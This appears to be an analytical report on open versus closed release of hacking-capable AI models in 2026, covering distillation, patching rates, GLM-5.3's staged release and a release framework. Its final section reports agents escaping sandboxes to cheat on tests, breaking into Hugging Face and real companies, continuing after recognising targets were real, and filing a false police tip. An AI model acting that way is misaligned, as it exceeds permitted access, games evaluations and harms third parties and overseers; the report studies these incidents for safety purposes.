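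Some evidence supports the earlier dates. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a test of long attacks, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly tested model had scored zero on another test of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models first completed some of that test's tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later.

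Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that Z.ai's founder expected to have an open rival to Fable before the end of 2026. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Closed competitors moved even faster. By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported outside tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's index later put the released Mythos Preview well ahead at exploitation, so the two models may not have been equal. Even so, OpenAI had come close within weeks using its own research. The head start can continue if a closed competitor also limits access, but the protection then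 depends on two companies' decisions instead of one.

### Distillation and theft

A developer can also catch up through distillation, which saves it some of the work of discovering how to get good answers. Distillation requires only the stronger model's outputs, so keeping the weights private does not prevent it.

Restricting access makes distillation harder. A competitor could not easily send millions of questions to Mythos Preview when only about 50 organisations were using it. That protection weakened in June, when Fable 5 went on sale to everyone. When Anthropic's classifiers detect what looks like distillation, they pass the request to Opus 4.8, but this doesn't stop attempts they fail to recognise.

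On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say the companies have made millions of requests since late 2024, spreading them over many accounts, cloud services and resellers to avoid detection. They allege that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. They also say that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, and that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage this strategy but do not direct it.

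TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations in the spring and said that Beijing took intellectual property seriously. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and that developers elsewhere use it too. The American agencies accept that the practice is common, but object to its scale and to the methods used to hide it.

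People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

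Fable 5 probably cannot explain most of K3's ability, because it was on sale for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last part of K3's training. Older American models had been available for much longer.

The Decoder suggests that K3's results on hacking tests fit the accusation. K3 was weak at writing exploits, and a developer copying Fable 5 would have had trouble getting examples of exploits because the classifiers routed such requests to another model. This is only a hypothesis, since a model built without distillation could have the same weakness. But if it is right, the classifiers that keep hackers from using Fable 5 also keep some of its most dangerous skills out of copies.

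Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are mixed on this point. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a new software-engineering test that could not have been in its training data, but the two were about equal at hacking.

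How much a restriction can achieve depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If Chinese developers are catching up mostly through distillation, better detection could lengthen their lag considerably. If they would have made most of their progress without it, even perfect detection would lengthen the lag only slightly.

Theft of the weights would end the lag immediately. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, although trade secrets are not the same as a finished model. Restricting a model because of its hacking ability also gives thieves a stronger reason to steal it.

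### Whether defenders used the time

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Companies that own their code patched it fairly quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. That tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use.

Open-source projects patched their flaws much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to project maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 patched out of 1,596 reported for flaws of every severity. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun and that its count probably missed some patches, but it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on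 average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public ledger where Anthropic records these flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. At the time of the check, in September, Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, and fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, which is still under 2 percent of the findings.

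These percentages probably overstate the danger, because most of the findings are unchecked and many will turn out to be minor. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. But the pace of fixes is still slow, at 421 flaws in five months, or about 84 a month. In May Anthropic expected its scans to yield nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. At 84 a month, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them all, which is far longer than any estimate of the capability lag.

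Outsiders have had trouble checking what the programme achieved. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it, and he rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But Garrity found that the totals in its ledger and dashboard did not match, and publishing matching totals would not have revealed any flaw.

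### What would have happened without the restriction

The slow patching weakens the case for restricting access, but it doesn't show that the extra time was worthless. Without the restriction, attackers would have had the model on the same day as defenders, with all of these flaws still open. The large companies in Project Glasswing fixed many of the flaws in their own software first, and billions of people use that software.

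GLM-5.2 gives some idea of what can happen when a model's weights are published. About a week after Z.ai released them, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get past the model's safeguards. Because the weights were public, no company could ban these hackers from using the model. The consultant added that most AI-written attacks seen so far were not very good, and that few criminals yet had the skill to use such models on a large scale. An open release of Mythos Preview in April might therefore have done less damage at first than Anthropic feared, but nobody could have withdrawn the model as criminals learned to use it.

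Anthropic also had options between full secrecy and open weights. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 as a closed model, and Epoch AI notes that no disaster followed. That is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, which was considerably better at exploitation, but it suggests that a developer can release a hosted model with good safeguards to the public without a long period of restricted access. Anthropic needed only nine weeks to build safeguards that it considered good enough.

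Much of Project Glasswing's work did not depend on keeping the weights private. Any developer or government could pay for scans, report the flaws and fund the volunteers who fix them, and that funding might now do more good than a better model. The head start that the project gave defenders did depend on control of the weights. An open-weight developer can also give defenders early access, but their head start ends the day it publishes the weights, even if they have not finished patching.

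## GLM-5.3: an open release delayed for safety testing

The Chinese company Z.ai gave defenders a short head start with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, before publishing its weights. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

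Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ending with open weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI took nine months, whereas Z.ai took about two weeks to release a model that can write working attacks.

### An ability that grew faster than Z.ai expected

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text. The company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it increased post-training.

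The gain was only partly a surprise, because Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, the score rose from 77.2 percent for GLM-5.2 to 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3, about level with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The model improved most at turning flaws into working attacks. Under a six-hour limit, it completed 130 of the 869 attack-writing tasks in ExploitGym. GLM-5.2 had completed 39, and GPT-5.6 completed 293.

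Since the base model did not change, Z.ai had mainly taught it to make better use of what it already knew. This fits the view that hacking depends more on skill than on facts, and suggests that leaving documents about cyberattacks out of the early training would have been an unreliable defence. It also suggests that the weights of GLM-5.2, public since June, already contained much of what GLM-5.3 needed. Another well-funded team could have trained them similarly. To predict what GLM-5.3 could do, a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have had to assume an attacker with an AI company's staff and computers, which few attackers have.

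### Which safeguards lasted

Z.ai described a mixture of limits on access, protections in the model and help for defenders. eWeek reports that the company restricted sensitive exploit features to vetted partners and added safeguards to reject malicious requests. Publishing the weights affected these measures differently:

| Measure | After publication |
|---|---|
| Access only for selected partners | Ended |
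| Exploit features only for vetted users | Z.ai can enforce this on its own service, but not on downloaded copies |
| Rejection of malicious requests | Refusals trained into the model remain until someone removes them; separate filters do not come with the weights |
| Reports of flaws to software maintainers | Continue as before |
| Scanning service for open-source projects | Continues for as long as Z.ai runs it |

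Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the published model. The most lasting measures were repairs to other people's software. Attackers cannot exploit a patched flaw, whichever model they use, so this kind of risk control is largely independent of the decision to release the weights.

By the day of the announcement, Z.ai's public ledger already listed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names two Chinese universities and six security firms that took part in the search for flaws, among them Qi An Xin and a laboratory at Tencent. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, which uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

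The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to examine its model but left most maintainers little time to prepare for it. Maintainers had needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview, and people who report flaws usually allow 90 days before publishing the details. Many flaws reported in the middle of August would still have been unpatched at the end of the month, and users often take even longer to install a patch.

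OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, and they can keep this requirement indefinitely. Z.ai's restrictions had to be temporary because it had promised to publish the weights. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones at hacking. Z.ai could still have changed its plans at that point.

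### What outside testers found

Four organisations published assessments of GLM-5.3 between mid-September and the end of October. The model was already public by then, so none of these results could affect the decision to release its weights.

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, published first, on 17 September, and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. One of its tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had used the same test on Kimi K3 in July. A model can score up to 16 points for each flaw, depending on how much control its attack gains over the program. GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 points, counting the best of three attempts at each flaw, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. K3 scored 32 percent, or about 5 points.

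Anthropic followed on 29 September with a comparison between GLM-5.3 and its own Mythos Preview. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a hosting company's blog, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent). A gap of six successes could easily be chance. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a report in The Decoder, adds that a lighter version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40.

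In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also report that GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse failed 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but accept that the model can also help defenders. CAISI had already reported in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with writing exploits, so Z.ai had reason to expect the problem.

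Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in these conclusions. Evidence that a rival soon matched Mythos Preview also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict that model in April. The comparison of safeguards is uneven because Anthropic's strongest public models have separate classifiers, so part of the difference comes from the form of release rather than from how carefully each company trained its model. The finding about GLM-5.3's ability is better supported, because CAISI and two other organisations also found a large improvement over earlier open models.

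One of them was Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. It gave the official version of GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out several dependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of the 13 at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but completing an attack once is weak evidence of how reliably the model could do so again.

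High scores on tests that use public code may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find flaws in private code it has never seen. Irregular's researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, it had made some use of code it remembered from training. Remembering the original program makes a flaw easier to spot, because the model can compare the original with the altered version. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers explicitly prohibited it from doing so.

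### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

Japan's AI Safety Institute had reported on 2 October that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That report covered GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been public for about a month. On 30 October the institute published a new assessment. It used the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, normally with one attempt at each.

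Its first test of GLM-5.3 produced an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The researchers found from the logs that the model had never submitted its work to the scoring program in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the new settings, and Claude Opus 4.8, tested for comparison, scored 5.22.

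With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 reached the most severe category of attack in 8 of the 41 tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. In seven of those eight, it achieved arbitrary code execution, meaning it could make the program run code of its choosing. UK AISI and CAISI had found that Kimi K3 never achieved this in the same 41 tasks. The tests of K3 and GLM-5.3 were not identical, but the contrast is large. Moonshot had promised K3's weights only about a month before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's.

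GLM-5.3 is also much smaller than K3, with 753 billion weights compared with 2.8 trillion. At half a byte per weight, its file would take up about 380 gigabytes, which would just fit in the memory of five 80-gigabyte chips. Running the model would require some additional memory. The Japanese institute estimated that its 41 tasks cost $679 in total at a hosted service's prices, or about $17 each.

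The institute warned against treating these results as proof that GLM-5.3 can break into a real browser. It tested V8 alone, without Chrome's other protections. The flaws were already known, so the model may have seen descriptions of them, or even complete attacks that exploit them, during training. The results don't show whether the model can find unknown flaws in V8.

A developer that had stopped after the failed first attempt, at 0.61 points, would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was worse at attacks than its predecessor. If an open-weight developer discovers such an error after release, it cannot restrict the model, so it needs stronger evidence beforehand that a low score reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test. The institute cautions that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it.

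### Defensive use and attacks

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defence, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". Its predecessor provides some evidence for this. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. GLM-5.2 was useful to a defender because it had weaker restrictions and could be used without an American company's approval, and an attacker could value it for the same reasons.

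The damage since publication is harder to judge. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of such attacks counts against the fear that an open model this capable would immediately cause an obvious disaster.

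It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because an attack can go unnoticed for months, and a victim who discovers one may be unable to tell which model the attacker used. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on cloud computers they had hijacked. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but the attack came before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

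GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page has shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which are easier to run on cheaper machines. Downloads don't measure misuse, since one company may download the files many times and most users are probably ordinary programmers. Le Fil IA reports that copies without safeguards were already circulating by the end of September.

### A framework for open releases

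In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an independent organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for deciding when and how to release an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues, who include three Z.ai employees, started from a general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They went through its six stages to find procedures that work only while a developer controls access, and proposed replacements for them:

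| Stage | What relies on the developer's control | What an open-weight developer does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Watching its own service for misuse | Works out beforehand what people could do with altered copies |
| Setting thresholds | Counting access limits and monitoring as protection | Sets lower limits, based on what a skilled attacker could extract |
| Analysing risks | Testing the model as deployed and monitoring it afterward | Attacks its own model before release and follows public copies afterward |
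| Deciding on release | Releasing a risky model under supervision | Restricts access or withholds the weights |
| Reducing risks | Checking users' identities and filtering requests | Filters training data and relies on hosting platforms for some checks |
| Governing | Relying on its own committees and reviews | Also needs similar processes at companies that adapt or host the model |

The risks Tse and colleagues identify include accidents as well as deliberate misuse. For example, a flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product built on it. They leave out loss of control, in which a model escapes human oversight, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears.

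Their reason for stricter thresholds starts with who can use the model. They describe four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. A closed developer can choose which of these people to admit, but published weights are available to all of them. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then use without having the team's skills.

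Tse and colleagues therefore judge a closed model by what it can do with its safeguards and monitoring in place, and an open model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get from it. In their view, a model crosses the threshold when the danger from its abilities, its users and the settings where people run it exceeds what society can withstand. The same model could be too dangerous to publish before companies have patched their software and acceptable afterward.

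This gives a clear reason to delay a release, because defenders can become less vulnerable in the meantime. But the framework has no formula for combining the four factors and no figure for how much lower the limit should be for open weights. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement instead. That is understandable, since nobody has a reliable way to measure society's resilience, but it gives a developer that wants to publish a great deal of freedom.

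The analysis stage, which is more demanding, should include an estimate of how much more dangerous the model becomes without its safeguards, a gap that tends to widen as models grow. Before publication, developers should also retrain and alter the model as an attacker might, and give auditors full access to its weights. Tse and colleagues call such worst-case tests necessary. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change, including to post-training. This is sensible, because all of GLM-5.3's new hacking ability came from post-training.

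After publishing the weights, the developer has to rely on indirect evidence. It can, for example, look at modified copies on public sites, watch for misuse of similar hosted models, or mark the weights to make copies easier to trace. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that even with these methods, the developer sees less than a closed developer can see of its own service.

At the decision stage, they sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes its safeguards or retrains it for harm. A yellow model calls for restricted or staged access, such as a hosted service or access for vetted researchers. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to be red, hosts, governments and possible victims have to respond instead.

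To reduce risk, Tse and colleagues favour filtering the training data. They also discuss encrypting the weights so that a model runs only with authorisation, but nobody has shown that this works for the largest models.

In the framework, Tse and colleagues leave open who should answer for harm done with an altered model, but they want everyone who adapts, hosts or deploys a model to have their own procedures. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai can answer for its testing, its decision to publish and its own hosted service, but not for what someone does with a downloaded copy.

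### Whether GLM-5.3 would have passed

Tse and colleagues use the GLM-5.3 release as an example of their approach in practice. Z.ai followed part of that approach by recognising a dangerous ability, letting vetted partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions and publishing the weights only after it had finished its evaluations. Z.ai was more cautious than its competitors usually are, since most developers of open-weight models publish little or no evidence of testing suited to open release.

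The framework calls for worst-case tests and recommends publishing evaluation data with the weights. Z.ai's model card gives scores on 16 benchmarks, three of them on hacking, but no results from safety tests or from attempts to alter the model. Z.ai may have run such tests during the two-week delay, but without the results, outsiders cannot tell what it learned or why it decided the model was ready.

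To qualify for full publication, GLM-5.3 would have had to be green even with its safeguards removed. The public evidence makes that doubtful. Its ability to write exploits was close to that of a model that Anthropic had considered in April to be too dangerous for general use. The official version also refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks, so someone who wanted help with them would not have needed to remove its refusals. This is a judgement about the evidence, not a formal score, because the framework takes its precise red lines from the earlier general framework.

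Two weeks of testing did not make GLM-5.3 less capable. The delay could have justified releasing the weights if the tests had shown that the model was less dangerous than Z.ai feared, or if defenders had repaired enough software in the meantime. Later assessments make the first unlikely, and two weeks was probably too short for the second. GLM-5.3 therefore looks more like a yellow model, suitable for Z.ai's service or for vetted users, at least until maintainers had more time to make repairs.

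Z.ai could make a reasonable case for publishing anyway. Defenders get a cheap model they can run on their own machines, and attackers who can pay for closed models may find ways around those models' safeguards. The framework also recommends less intensive checks for releases much less capable than the best closed models. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

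But comparing a model with the best closed one can make it seem safer than it is. As closed models improve, an ability that once needed the strictest checks can come to need only light ones, even if the software it can attack is still unpatched. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by asking developers to review the cumulative effect of successive releases. That review would need to measure whether people had fixed their software as well as how far the newest closed model had moved ahead.

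Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before testing was over. Thinking Machines, by contrast, held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished its tests. A fixed date helps customers plan, but it pressures testers to finish on time and makes a bad result more embarrassing. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights once its evaluations and preparations were complete, but they do not say what result would have stopped the release.

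## The agent accidents of 2026 in open and closed models

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because people might deliberately use it to attack others. AI models can also do harm that nobody asked for. The person running the model doesn't want these accidents and so has reason to keep its safeguards and install corrections, whereas someone who wants to cause harm has reason to remove the safeguards and ignore updates.

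The best-documented accidents of 2026 involved agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Several happened during hacking tests. In these tests, developers usually run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer system meant to keep it off the internet, and turn off some safeguards to measure its full ability.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one sold to customers also took part.

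The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. Some of its exercises were unintentionally impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They gained nothing from it, because many already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted.

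OpenAI had missed several warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but they said there was no need to stop it. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day.

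Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI then shut down the research model, locked away its weights and paused some of its training. It now requires monitors to read the written reasoning of any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI already had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

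### Claude in tests and on real websites

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. All three accidents happened in tests built by Irregular, the company that later tested GLM-5.3. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

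In the most serious case, the invented target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it continued. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. The third model, a research prototype, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three accidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

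Anthropic at first considered these accidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company paused its hacking tests while it built a program that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

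The UK AI Security Institute reported a related accident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did in hacking tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

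Other accidents happened outside hacking tests. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model already on sale, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form saying it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and that investigators never received it.

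Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the police tip as one of several kinds of unintended action. In others, Claude got around limits on its tools or reached data that required payment or permission. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world effects minimal, but Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access in all its internal tests.

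### Meta's model and Kimi K3

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also reached an outside company's systems during a test. 衡宇 (2026), in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, reports that Meta was working with Irregular, as Anthropic had been, and that the test environment was again misconfigured. Both developers therefore had accidents in tests involving the same contractor, and the faulty set-ups were unrelated to either company's decision about releasing weights.

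Kimi K3 is the only open-weight model in these cases. The American security company Frontier Security found that K3 had left a sandbox during a hacking test and gone online to look for answers. K3 found them on public sites such as GitHub and attacked nobody. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the sandbox had a hole, but argued that K3's use of it showed a lack of safeguards that other leading models have.

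That comparison is weak because the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic did considerably more damage in their own tests, although the developers had turned off some of the models' safeguards. K3's milder accident does not show that open models are safer either, since K3 did not need to attack anyone to get the answers.

Responsibility for K3's escape is also disputed. Frontier Security had used a free testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute and said it had kept the default settings. The institute called the company's account inaccurate and irresponsible, because users have to configure the tool for their own needs. Moonshot had trained the model but did not run the test. Anthropic's accidents also involved two organisations, but Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

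### How long the accidents stayed hidden

| Accident | Availability of the model | Who noticed | Time until the public learned whose model it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Main model never released; GPT-5.6 Sol on sale | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 10 days |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | Two models offered to customers, one internal | Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest of the three |
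| False tip to Philadelphia police | On sale | Anthropic | 83 days |
| Kimi K3 leaving its sandbox | Weights public | Frontier Security | Within three weeks of K3's launch |

Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January, more than seven months before the company disclosed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of test records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

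The victims did not reliably notice these accidents. Anthropic's first report covered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had noticed nothing. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic could trace its accidents because it had kept records of what its models did. Someone running an open-weight model can keep the same records, but the model's developer cannot search them, and other people may never learn that they exist.

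### What withholding the weights could have prevented

Withholding the weights could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had already withheld them. The same applies to Claude's accidents, which happened in tests run by Anthropic or its partners. The measures that failed were isolation, monitoring and rules about when to stop, and any developer can apply these to its own tests, whether or not it later releases the weights. Developers can therefore control the risk of accidents before release largely separately from the decision to release the weights.

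After release, the comparison is less favourable to open weights. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the model's tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. These protections are part of OpenAI's service, so people running a similar open-weight model would have to build their own, and some would do it badly or not at all. The figure comes from OpenAI's own tests on one set of hacking exercises, so the benefit in ordinary use may be quite different.

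One advantage of open weights is that whoever runs the model can read all of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors use to catch bad behaviour. Companies that sell access to closed models often hide some of this reasoning to protect their technology. A careful bank or hospital could therefore monitor an open model more closely than a closed one, but releasing the weights also gives the model to people who will not monitor it.

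The worst known accidents of 2026 involved closed models, so they give Concordia AI and Z.ai no reason to add loss of control to their framework. But they are weak evidence that open release is harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records and published what they found, while nobody can search the records of everyone who has downloaded K3. OpenAI also expects open models to match its research model soon, so open models may have had milder accidents so far partly because they were less capable.

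### Correcting or withdrawing a faulty model

People who consider the release decision decisive can reply that only the developer of a closed model can correct or withdraw it for every user after an accident.

OpenAI's response shows the extent of this control. By 23 July it had shut down the work using the research model and closely related models, and it later stopped all training and use of models derived from the research model. This was not simple even inside one company, and on 29 July staff found another version still running. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could not have listed every copy, let alone stopped them all.

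A closed developer can also end a single customer's access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company from its Mythos model after the White House raised concerns about the company's links to China. A developer could do the same to a customer whose agents kept causing accidents. After its own accidents, Anthropic asked all outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to keeping tests offline by default, checking that exercises are solvable and telling the model what it may not touch. An open-weight developer can publish the same advice but cannot refuse access to a tester who ignores it.

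These powers do not help until someone discovers the fault. Suppose a faulty model causes 100 accidents a week. A closed developer that corrects it for everyone after four weeks has allowed 400. If an open-weight developer publishes a correction just as quickly, and users responsible for 80 percent of the accidents install it, the remaining copies still cause 20 accidents a week. That adds 960 over the other 48 weeks of the year, for a total of 1,360. But a closed developer that takes 14 weeks to find the fault has allowed 1,400 by then. These numbers are invented, but the delay is realistic, since Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to find the earliest of the three accidents it reported in July.

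More users will probably install a correction aimed at accidents than one aimed at misuse, but some honest users will keep the old version because they never hear of the fault or because a new version might disrupt their work.

Developers may also choose not to withdraw a model when they can. OpenAI said that the accident had not affected the availability of its products, and Anthropic's partners were still using Mythos 5 at the end of August. Both companies focused on the testing conditions, which was reasonable because the models had run without their usual safeguards. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it reported in July. It had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but that followed a government order rather than an accident.

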